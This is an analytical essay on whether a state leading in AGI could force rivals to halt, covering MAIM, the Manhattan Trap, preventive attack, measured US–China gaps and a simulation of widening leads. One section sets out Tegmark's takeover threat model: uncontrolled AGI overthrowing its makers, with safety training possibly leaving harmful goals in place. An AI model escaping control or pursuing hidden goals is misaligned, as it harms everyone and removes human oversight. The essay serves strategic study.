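The Chinese reaction was much as Branwen had predicted. Hu Xijin, a former chief editor in China's state media, warned that China would answer strikes on its data centers with missiles on the American homeland, according to 三立新聞網's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*, a Taiwanese news report. Hu does not make Chinese policy, and threats are easy to make. Governments do bomb data centers. Iran hit Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already in a conflict with the United States, and neither of the countries it hit has nuclear weapons.

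### A race that nobody wins

Branwen assumes that the leader's AGI does what the leader wants, but Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it or give it goals that match those of its owners. If they build it before solving that problem, he expects the machines to take over and the country that built them to lose along with everyone else. He calls this a suicide race because both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up ahead.

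Tegmark's evidence is that most safety work on language models has trained them not to produce harmful text, which he thinks may leave harmful goals in place. AI companies also spend far less on control than on making their systems more capable. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that people could lose control of AGI, though unlike him they expect to avoid it.

Tegmark's objection applies at the second step of the six-step argument, earlier than Branwen's, because a leader cannot turn AGI into weapons if the AGI does not obey. Branwen grants that the leader could reach AGI and build its weapons, and asks how it would then get a rival to stop. That question matters only if Tegmark is wrong, but refuting Tegmark would not make it easier, so a defender of the strategy has to answer both objections.

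The danger could also weaken the strategy even if no catastrophe occurred. A careful government that was unsure of its AGI would test it thoroughly before letting it near weapons, which would use up months of its lead. A government could keep its lead by skipping those tests, but it would then run the risk Tegmark describes.

One reader of *The Hopium Wars* replied that the real disagreement was over which danger is greater, loss of control or permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would mean permanent authoritarianism might accept a considerable risk of losing control. Tegmark answered that even for that person, building AGI made no sense without a convincing plan for controlling it. His answer is persuasive if loss of control is close to certain, but a government frightened enough of its rival might still accept a chance of around one in ten.

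Tegmark wants both countries to develop tool AI, which people can control, and to hold back AGI until its makers can give numerical safety guarantees like those regulators demand for nuclear reactors. China would then halt AGI development for its own protection, without any American threat. Once both countries had adopted such standards, though, he would have them jointly coerce the rest of the world into following. Another reader objected that if tool AI means controllable AI, the proposal amounts to building AI safely without explaining how to do so.

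### Winning battles without getting a halt

Even if the leader keeps control of its AGI and is willing to fight, the political scientist Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects it to achieve less than Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War suggests. Weisiger argues that competent armies make themselves unpredictable, so no single plan is sure to beat them. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have ended with the German army surrounded. An AGI might find the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still fail.

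Armies also adapt. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple netting. Weisiger thinks AGI would widen the gap between modern armies and unprepared ones, such as Iraq's, but would give a smaller advantage over an advanced military without AGI, such as China's. He is also doubtful about cyberattacks, because an AGI would have no reliable way into systems cut off from outside networks, though Stuxnet did get into one.

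Weisiger's examples mostly involve armies with fairly similar technology and months or years to respond, whereas Aschenbrenner imagines a gap of decades opening within a year or two. Netting may stop today's drones but do nothing against whatever a million automated engineers design next. Weisiger's stronger argument is that new weapons wear out and get destroyed, so the leader could use its advantage only as fast as its factories could replace them. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories, but they would need time too.

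Weisiger adds that victory on the battlefield often fails to produce the political result the winner wanted. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it preferred. On the EA Forum, a critic of "AGI realism" (Aschenbrenner's name for his outlook) wrote that this happens because most wars are limited. The American economy was nearly 1,200 times the size of Afghanistan's, and the United States spent $2.3 trillion on the war, yet the Taliban returned to power in 2021. The United States could probably have won if it had committed all its resources, but it never cared enough to do so.

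A leading state might care much more about a rival's AGI than it did about Afghanistan, and the critic grants that technology counts for more when a country thinks its survival is at stake. But the same belief would make the rival resist harder. The critic notes that governments often choose independence over economic gain, which makes an offer to share AI's benefits less likely to persuade them. The critic also points out that India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, near the peak of American power and in the middle of the period that Amodei hopes AI could make permanent.

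### Whether a halt is worth forcing

The leading state might also decide that it can tolerate its rival's AGI. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue for restraint, a strategy that relies on trade and diplomacy and avoids military commitments abroad. On this view, American nuclear weapons already keep the country safe, so China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten American survival. A Chinese lead would matter only if it grew large enough to endanger the American homeland.

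Coercion can hurt the side that uses it. China controls 98 percent of the world's gallium supply and processes 90 percent of its rare earths, and AI hardware needs such minerals. During a recent trade dispute, China restricted exports of critical minerals before backing down. If the state leading in AI put pressure on China's AI program, it might run short of materials for its own.

Advising restraint makes sense only while nuclear deterrence holds. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence would overcome that deterrence. If he is right, the exception Lonergan and Jensen allow for would become the norm.

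Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that does not depend on winning the race to AGI in their RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that an all-out race is dangerous in itself when states believe the first to finish will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled forces. A country that did this could get through the arrival of AGI whoever built it first, and it would have less need to stop others from building it.

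None of these critics denies that a leader could become much stronger than its rivals. Branwen grants the winner millions of AGIs and a year without competition. Weisiger expects significant military benefits, especially in the longer term, and Tegmark's warning depends on AGI being powerful enough to overthrow governments. CNAS counts new military capabilities among the ways AGI could shift the balance of power, but says the shift would not be automatic. If the critics are right, a leader is less likely to use its superiority to force a halt, and less likely to succeed if it tries. But a rival government has to make its plans before it knows whether the leader will hold back.

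## The case that rivals would act before the leader is superior

A government that expects the leader to dictate terms to it next year can still act this year. If it can wreck or slow the leader's AI program while that program is still vulnerable, the leader may never be able to demand a halt. In that case, Amodei's bargain and Branwen's list of options would start too late, because both assume the leader has already won.

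### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, conclude that rivals would act before the leader is superior from two assumptions that they think advocates of racing have to make. The first is that superintelligence would give the state that builds it first a decisive military advantage, which is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. The second is that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. Advocates need the first assumption because finishing second would otherwise be tolerable, and the second because otherwise no rival would be racing the United States. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who makes both assumptions should expect a race to be extremely dangerous, but they don't argue that either assumption is true.

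The first assumption requires a sudden leap in military power. If AI improved military power gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or they could see early that the leader was gaining an advantage and intervene. The leap must also undermine nuclear deterrence. But a nuclear-armed rival would regard any project expected to produce such a leap as a threat to its existence, and would have to stop it before it was finished.

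Attacking American data centers would risk a nuclear war, which would be no better for China than subjugation. Katzke and Futerman reply that a limited attack might not escalate, because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the states in second place regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is modest evidence, because the players didn't face the real consequences of war.

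To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rival puts the loss from American domination and the loss from a major war at 100 each. It thinks the leader has a 70 percent chance of coming to dominate it if left alone, and that covert sabotage has a 30 percent chance of preventing this. Sabotage then reduces its expected loss from domination by 21 (0.7 × 0.3 × 100), so it is worth trying if the chance of starting a war is below 21 percent. Missile strikes with a 60 percent chance of success would reduce that loss by 42, but if the rival thought they had a 50 percent chance of starting a war, it would do better to wait. A rival that saw only a 20 percent chance of domination would gain just 6 from sabotage. The more a rival agrees with Aschenbrenner about what superintelligence can do, the more risk it should accept to stop someone else from getting it.

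The rival could also try to steal the leader's AI. If it succeeds, it keeps pace and the leader gains no superiority. If the leader's security is too good for that, the rival has more reason to attack. Very tight security would probably concentrate the project in a few places, which makes an attack easier. On this argument, the better security that Aschenbrenner wants at American AI companies would protect their lead but also make an attack on them more likely.

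Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the leader could avoid a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not have realized what superintelligence could do. But then, the two argue, the leader would have no reason to race.
- It might hide how close it was. They think this unlikely, because rivals can monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the activity of researchers.
- Its rivals might expect to win the race themselves. That requires a very close race, in which the leader has no time to spare for safety.

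They dismiss the possibility of an unaware rival too quickly. A rival's unawareness removes the reason to race only if a state is racing in self-defense. Branwen imagined a China with no interest in reaching AGI first, and Amodei wants to use a lead for more than avoiding defeat. A leader with such ambitions might finish its first AGI while its rivals were still unconcerned. The rivals would then have to decide whether to fight over what the leader did next.

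The danger of war should also affect whether the leader races. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But if building also brought a 15 percent chance of a disastrous war, the total chance of disaster would be 23.5 percent, and the United States would do better to hold back.

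Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma. Each state likes mutual restraint best, but would rather race if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two payoffs, but their text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will is greater than one in nine. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be greater than 50 percent. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state races whatever it expects the other to do.

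In RAND's model, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, governments weigh the perceived benefits of being first against perceived risks such as uncontrolled AGI and war between great powers. Katzke and Futerman set the value of winning as low as 2 because they expect war, loss of control or a domestic seizure of power to spoil the victory. A government confident of avoiding all three would set it much higher.

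### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a strategy on the likelihood that rivals would intervene. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their strategy is MAIM, the threat of sabotage that MIRI's study examined. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

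Any great power can make this threat against any other. China or Russia could threaten an American project, and the United States could threaten a Chinese one. Rivals would be at the leader's mercy if it kept control of a superintelligence, and the AI itself would threaten them if the leader lost control. Even a rival that trusted the leader's intentions would therefore have some reason to stop the project.

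Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses. A rival would begin by spying on the project and might then secretly interfere with the training of AI models. If that was not enough, it could turn to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on the data centers, and in the worst case to a wider conflict. Fear of the more severe responses should encourage the leader to settle while the rival is still using the milder ones.

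They believe that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, even without a treaty. An advanced AI project depends on large data centers that are hard to hide and fairly easy to sabotage, and the great powers already have spies, hackers and missiles. They also oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because its supporters assume that rivals would accept lasting inferiority while they could still prevent it. They want the United States to stay competitive in AI without trying to monopolize it.

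"Superintelligence Strategy" calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) a form of deterrence, but in Schelling's terms much of it is compellence, because the leader's program is already running and the rival wants it to stop or slow down. The rival has an advantage that the maker of a compellent threat often lacks, because successful sabotage sets the program back whether or not the leader's government gives in.

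The CNAS proposal to plan for strikes on Chinese data centers, in case China comes close to AGI first, follows the logic of MAIM, with the United States as the rival acting against the leader. But Mazarr finds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither government yet seems to expect a sudden and decisive shift in power. MAIM may therefore be a better description of what the great powers could do to each other than of what they currently intend.

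### Whether China would act and America would yield

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), takes the United States as the leader and breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months.
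3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a third world war.

Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 percent and each of the others about 60 percent, provided the earlier ones hold. Multiplied together, these figures also give the chances of the argument failing at each point:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects this but does not seriously delay the American program | 28% |
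| China delays the program and the United States presses on | 17% |
| China delays the program and the United States backs down | 25% |

These are one analyst's guesses, but they imply a 42 percent chance of serious Chinese interference, much higher than the chance that MAIM works as its proponents hope. The third row is the most dangerous outcome because two nuclear powers would be in open confrontation and neither would have backed down.

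Delaney also distinguishes between a prediction and a recommendation that earlier critics had sometimes confused. The prediction is that threats or attacks will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that the two countries should advance slowly together, each under threat of sabotage by the other. The recommendation could be wrong even if the prediction is right, since the threats could be likely to end in nuclear war.

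China might not see the danger in time. Influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A very fast advance could take China by surprise, while a very slow one would let it keep up. Delaney thinks an advance lasting months or years would leave China time to respond.

Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps" and at different times in different fields. There would then be no single moment when one country could impose its will on the rest. If Mazarr is right, China has little reason to attack, but the leader also never gains the overwhelming superiority that would make a rival halt its AI program.

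Even an alarmed China would have trouble deciding when to act. The United States could enlarge its data centers and training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. The obvious trigger would be AI that improves itself, but David Abecassis argued in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that it is hard to say where self-improvement begins. In reply, Delaney notes that vague threats can work. Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but the uncertainty still restrains them. China could also begin with small acts of sabotage, which would show the United States roughly where the limits were and leave time to negotiate.

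Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, consider this vagueness dangerous. Each side would watch the other's AI programs "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and either might misread what it saw and start a war. They also doubt the threat is believable, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. And a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack, so the threat might encourage the leader to hurry.

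The point about hundreds of targets is convincing if the rival wants to cripple a whole industry, but it might need to disrupt only a few sites to delay the most advanced project. However, Delaney had earlier co-written *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* with Peter Wildeford, and the later analysis includes the objection that the United States could carry on in hardened underground data centers or spread its training runs over many places. It also includes a reply that compute is currently very centralized, and that moving or protecting it would take time and money, which might let China catch up. Sabotage could also do harm without destroying anything, because American officials who suspected that China had tampered with their AI might not trust it with military tasks.

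Branwen objected that hacking Chinese AI projects only delays them. Chinese attacks on American projects would also only cause delay, but a delay is more useful to the side that is behind. A rival one year behind could catch up if the leader were delayed twice by six months and the rival's own program continued undisturbed. Branwen's point that governments prefer stopgaps also suggests that China would stay on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder and put off any decision to use missiles.

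Whether the United States would back down is also uncertain. Its public has little interest in AI dominance and a strong interest in avoiding nuclear war. China might make backing down easier by limiting its own AI too. If it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. American leaders might also think the threats were a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" with little result, or they might refuse to look weak. And if Abecassis is right about how much governments hope to gain from AGI, a president might accept a lot of damage to get it.

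### Preventive attack

Political scientists have long studied why states attack rivals that are growing stronger. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this work to AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the four variables in the RAND study:

- The expected shift in power. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up. Rapid self-improvement by AI would take that time away.
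- The effectiveness of preventive action. An attack is more promising if AGI depends on a few huge data centers than if the leader has many smaller ones.
- Its costs. Against the United States or China, these could include nuclear retaliation.
- How inevitable conflict seems. The rival asks whether the leader, once stronger, would attack it or make excessive demands.

The strategies of Amodei and Aschenbrenner directly affect the last of these. A leader that announces that it plans to become superior and then get its rivals to give up their programs tells them that large demands are coming.

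RAND's analysis suggests that preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The risk is even higher if they expect the change to happen quickly and the first mover's advantage to endure. The case for racing rests on almost exactly the same beliefs. Aschenbrenner's bargain can work only if the rival also comes to hold them, ideally after it is too late for an attack to help.

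Clark also thinks that when advisers explain to governments how powerful AI may become, they help officials prepare but could persuade them to attack.

Two of the study's findings count against the view that rivals would strike first. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a preventive war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, so the leader may be the more likely attacker. This makes sense because a rival acting before AGI exists has only forecasts, while a leader that already has AGI knows what it would lose by letting others catch up. Branwen may still be right that the leader would probably not attack, since an attack by the leader could be more likely than one by a rival and still be unlikely. But a rival that feared such an attack would have another reason to interfere early, or at least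 to hide its own program.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract republished in Argentina, suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will do could make pressure to act especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could improve stability by bringing clarity sooner. Clarity would alarm a rival that learned it was losing, however, even though it would calm one that learned it was safe. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that unbridled competition invites disaster.

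Exercises and formal models offer a little more evidence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of crisis exercises in which participants advised a simulated American national security adviser. Those who believed that the first state to reach AGI would gain an advantage urged a more aggressive response. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. In the model, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, and the possibility of preemptive strikes adds instability. This result supports the logic of MAIM more than it supports the claim that MAIM would be safe. Like any such result, it depends on the payoffs the modeler chose.

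Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why nuclear-armed states might hold back from attacking a rival's AI program. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the program. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine strikes on data centers, because a state would be attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless.

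Against this, they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. A government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, particularly if the rival's AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. But an intelligence explosion may not be evident at first. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a feedback loop are arguably visible already in the work that AI coding agents do for AI engineers. If they are right, the process has begun without provoking a war, and a government that waits for an unmistakable sign may act too late.

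The two sides could also disagree about who was ahead. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and one side may have secretly penetrated the other's systems. Each might then enter a war expecting to win. Such a war may be most likely over Taiwan, whose chip factories raise the stakes of an old dispute. It could start for older reasons and then spread to American data centers, since attacking them would seem less extreme once the United States and China were already fighting.

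### Resilience in place of threats

Frelinger and Mueller designed their Rideout strategy to remove the temptation to attack, drawing inspiration from developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr explains that this comparison favors resilience over MAIM because Cold War stability rested on each superpower's second-strike capability, whereas MAIM depends on each side being able and willing to strike first.

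Under Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, though he accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and disperse and protect its data centers. Burdette and Demelash also favor dispersed and hardened data centers with spare capacity.

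Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to work might keep American AI projects below the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see what the projects were doing and disrupt them with cyberattacks, which are less likely to start a war than missile strikes.

In the invented example from earlier, if better protection cut the chance that sabotage succeeds from 30 to 10 percent, the rival would accept only a 7 percent risk of war to attempt it, down from 21 percent. But the rival might also take the new defenses as a sign that the leader was preparing to dominate it. Suppose it now put the chance of domination at 90 percent, and the defenses did nothing against missiles. Strikes would then save it 54 on average, up from 42, and a 50 percent chance of war would no longer deter it. Protecting only against hackers could therefore make a missile attack more likely.

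A rival can also disperse and harden its own data centers. If both sides did this well, neither could gain much from a preventive attack, and the leader would find it much harder to end the rival's program by force. To get the rival to stop, the leader would have to make an offer the rival wanted to accept, or threaten much more than data centers.

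## How long and how large a lead the strategy needs

To coerce a rival with weapons developed using AGI, the leading state has to stay ahead long enough to build them, show the rival that they work and give the rival's government time to respond.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader reaches AGI 12 months before its rival, then needs 18 months to build new weapons, two to demonstrate them and three to wait for an answer. The rival would reach AGI six months before the leader's weapons were ready. If the rival also took 18 months to build weapons, it would have them 30 months after the leader reached AGI. The leader would therefore be stronger for a year, which is long enough to demonstrate its weapons and wait for an answer, but it would be asking the rival to give up an AGI it already had. To get a halt before the rival reached AGI, the leader would need a lead of more than 23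 months, or much faster production.

The leading state can't do much to shorten the wait for a rival's decision. In November 1990 the United Nations Security Council gave Iraq 47 days to leave Kuwait, and Iraq only had to withdraw its army. A government deciding whether to give up AGI would probably ask for more time, especially if it expected to catch up in the meantime.

### The measured gap

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier by this measure was American, and Chinese models were an average of seven months behind, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. For early 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind closed models. A Mozilla report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's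 open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, gives the same figure for Chinese open-weight models.

Other analysts measure the gap in percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run China Daily. But a small percentage can mean a long delay. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models, scored 145, a difference of 6 percent. Epoch AI also found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace the difference equals more than seven months of progress.

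Even the gap in months depends on how one measures it. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in steps, so a trailing model rarely matches an earlier leading one exactly. An analyst can measure from the leading model that scored just above it, from the one that scored just below it, or from smooth lines fitted to all the scores. Epoch's four-month gap for open-weight models was also an eight-point gap, which would take almost seven months to close at the usual 14 points a year. Either the frontier was rising faster than usual in early 2026, or the steps between releases distorted the measurement.

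The gap in compute is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18 percent of the chips, but its chips are weaker.

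China's own production won't close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that the site, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest AI data center in the United States. Smuggling has helped China more. By Epoch's median estimate, smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China.

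The world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). At that rate, China would take about 20 months to reach the present American level of computing capacity, whereas its models are four to seven months behind.

After AGI, the hardware gap might matter more, because compute limits how many copies of an AI a country can run. A rival with an equally good model but a seventh of the compute could run only a seventh as many copies.

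Benchmarks mostly cover models that companies have released, and a company may be using a better one internally. Chip estimates show where the chips are, but not who rents them. Neither benchmarks nor chip estimates show how well an army uses AI or how fast a country can build drones. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect China to win if the United States paces its AI development misread what China can do. The compute figures support Vagle's argument better than the benchmark scores do.

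### How a lead could grow

A lead of seven months today could be longer or shorter by the time someone builds AGI. An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, would lengthen it. Wide use of the leading developer's AI could also lengthen it, because the developer would see more of the AI's mistakes and could correct them. Profits also affect the lead because they pay for hardware. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. If a country stopped buying chips, its share of the world's compute would halve in about seven months.

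Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes an American debate over whether to enforce chip controls strictly or trade them away in deals with China, and treats self-improving AI as central to that debate. If self-improvement greatly speeds up AI progress, chips sold to a rival shortly before it begins could be worth far more than the same chips sold a few years earlier.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a mathematical model of all three effects for RAND. The title refers to a lead that reinforces itself and keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it is purely economic.

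Sytsma tracks several gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap, *x*, is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap, *z*, is the difference in how much work they have AI do, and the hardware gap, *h*, is the difference in their capacity to run it. Some versions add a gap in other capital, such as buildings and machines. Together these determine the income gap, *y*. All of them are on a logarithmic scale, where 0 is parity, 0.7 is a twofold lead and 4.6 is a hundredfold one. Once the leader's initial head start is over, the gaps change each year as follows (with some of Sytsma's symbols simplified):

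- change in *x* = *a* × *x* + *β* × *z*
- change in *z* = *ρ* × *x* + *b* × *z*, minus a penalty if *z* is larger than *h*
- change in *h* = *μ* × *y* + *c* × *h*

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* describe what each gap would do on its own. If *a* is negative, the follower catches up by copying and doing its own research, and a value of −0.14 halves the technology gap in five years. If *a* is positive, better AI speeds up AI research and the gap widens by itself, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. Sytsma always sets *b* and *c* to negative values. The other terms link the gaps: *β* is how much the leader learns from deployment, *ρ* is how much better technology encourages deployment, and *μ* is how much extra income goes into hardware. When hardware is scarce, the leader learns only from the AI it can run, so *h* replaces *z* in the first line.

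With plenty of hardware and a negative *a*, a lead widens only if

*β* × *ρ* > *a* × *b*

The left side measures the strength of the loop between learning and deployment, and the right side measures how strongly the follower catches up. If *a* and *b* are both −0.2, the right side is 0.04. The lead then shrinks if *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, which makes the left side 0.01, and grows if they are both 0.3, which makes it 0.09. If the gaps in technology and deployment start out equal, a twofold lead in income would fall to about 1.4-fold after seven years with the lower values of *β* and *ρ* and rise to fourfold with the higher ones.

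A hardware shortage slows the leader down but does not necessarily help the follower. The leader can still pull away if it spends enough of its extra income on chips and learns enough from running them. During a shortage, the lead widens if *β* × *μ* is greater than *a* × (*c* + *μ*).

For a leader that wants to force a halt, though, whether the lead is shrinking or growing matters less than whether it stays large enough for long enough. A twofold lead that shrinks to 1.4-fold over seven years would still outlast the time needed to build the weapons, demonstrate them and wait for rivals to give in. A growing lead could still be too small to frighten any rival.

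### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows the right values for these terms, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). The runs were divided equally among head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and between economies that invest quickly and slowly. During the head start, the leader gained in technology, deployment and hardware for reasons outside the model. These gains then faded, and each run continued to year 20.

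In about 21 percent of the runs, the follower caught up or was on course to do so. In 28 percent the lead was of the kind that keeps widening, but the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent larger after 20 years. In the remaining 51 percent, or 2,024 runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. A longer head start made this extreme result more common:

| Length of head start | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, slow investment |
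|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The follower caught up in 20 to 24 percent of runs, whatever the head start.

The 51 percent depends on how often the simulation assumed an intelligence explosion, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that AGI brings dominance. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, which built an intelligence explosion into about five-eighths of the runs. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Roughly 78 percent of the runs with an intelligence explosion ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of those without one. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion had only a 10 percent chance of happening would get about a 13 percent chance of a hundredfold gap from the same simulation.

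The top of that range is also partly guesswork. Sytsma started from a published estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and chose four. Sytsma then assumed that half of this progress would matter for the broader economy and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader. Different assumptions could easily double or halve the result.

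Even with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took an average of about ten years to appear. A leader surely wouldn't need to be 100 times richer than its rival to frighten it, and weapons might improve faster than incomes. But a decade of growth won't help a government that expects its rival to have AGI next year.

### Why late intervention does less

Sytsma also tested two packages of measures the follower could take once the leader's income was five times its own. In full-stack denial, the follower slows the leader's investment in hardware and restricts the leader's access to advanced chips. In ecosystem containment, the follower keeps the leader's AI out of foreign markets.

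Among runs that had been heading for a hundredfold gap, the strongest form of denial prevented it in 93 percent of those without an intelligence explosion but only 12 percent of those with one. Containment prevented it in 19 percent and 1 percent. The explosion matters because strong denial lowers *a* by only 0.06. That can bring the whole system back towards balance if *a* was already negative, but if *a* was 0.3, it is still 0.24 and the technology gap keeps widening by itself.

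Acting earlier helped even in the runs with an intelligence explosion. Strong denial that began earlier prevented the hundredfold gap in about a quarter of them, because a smaller gap takes longer to grow that large. Sytsma concludes that timing can matter more than the strength of the measures. This gives a rival a reason to interfere before it is sure it needs to, as Katzke and Futerman expect.

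China would probably do worse than Sytsma's follower, because denial requires control over the leader's supplies. The United States and its partners control most of the advanced chip supply. China could restrict exports of critical minerals, but it has no comparable control over America's chip supply.

Sytsma's results also depend on assuming that AGI can do any human job, works reliably and never escapes control. The model has only two blocs, with no alliances, and the strength of each feedback stays the same for 20 years. If the follower caught up faster as the gap grew, fewer leads would keep widening, and those that did would eventually level off. In an appendix, Sytsma drops the assumption that AGI can replace humans completely and finds that this changes the timing but does not rule out dominance.

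Sytsma also says that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can coerce anyone. A state with 100 times its rival's income could afford more weapons, but it would still have to build them and persuade the rival that it would use them.

### How a lead could shrink

In Sytsma's model, copying makes *a* more negative. If a rival instead stole the files that make up the leader's best AI model, the technology gap would fall to zero overnight. The hardware gap would remain, so the rival would have the same AGI but could run far fewer copies of it.

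Imitation may partly explain how Chinese companies stay close with so little compute. American agencies have accused six of them of training their models on American ones, according to *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026), though analysts say Chinese laboratories have also become more efficient. A leader could make imitation harder by keeping its best models private, but it would then earn less and learn less from its users, which would weaken two of the effects that might lengthen its lead.

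If open-weight models stay four months behind the frontier, any country with enough chips is only four months behind too. A coalition that wanted to stop every rival would have to deal with many more governments than China's, and it could not take back a model that people had already downloaded.

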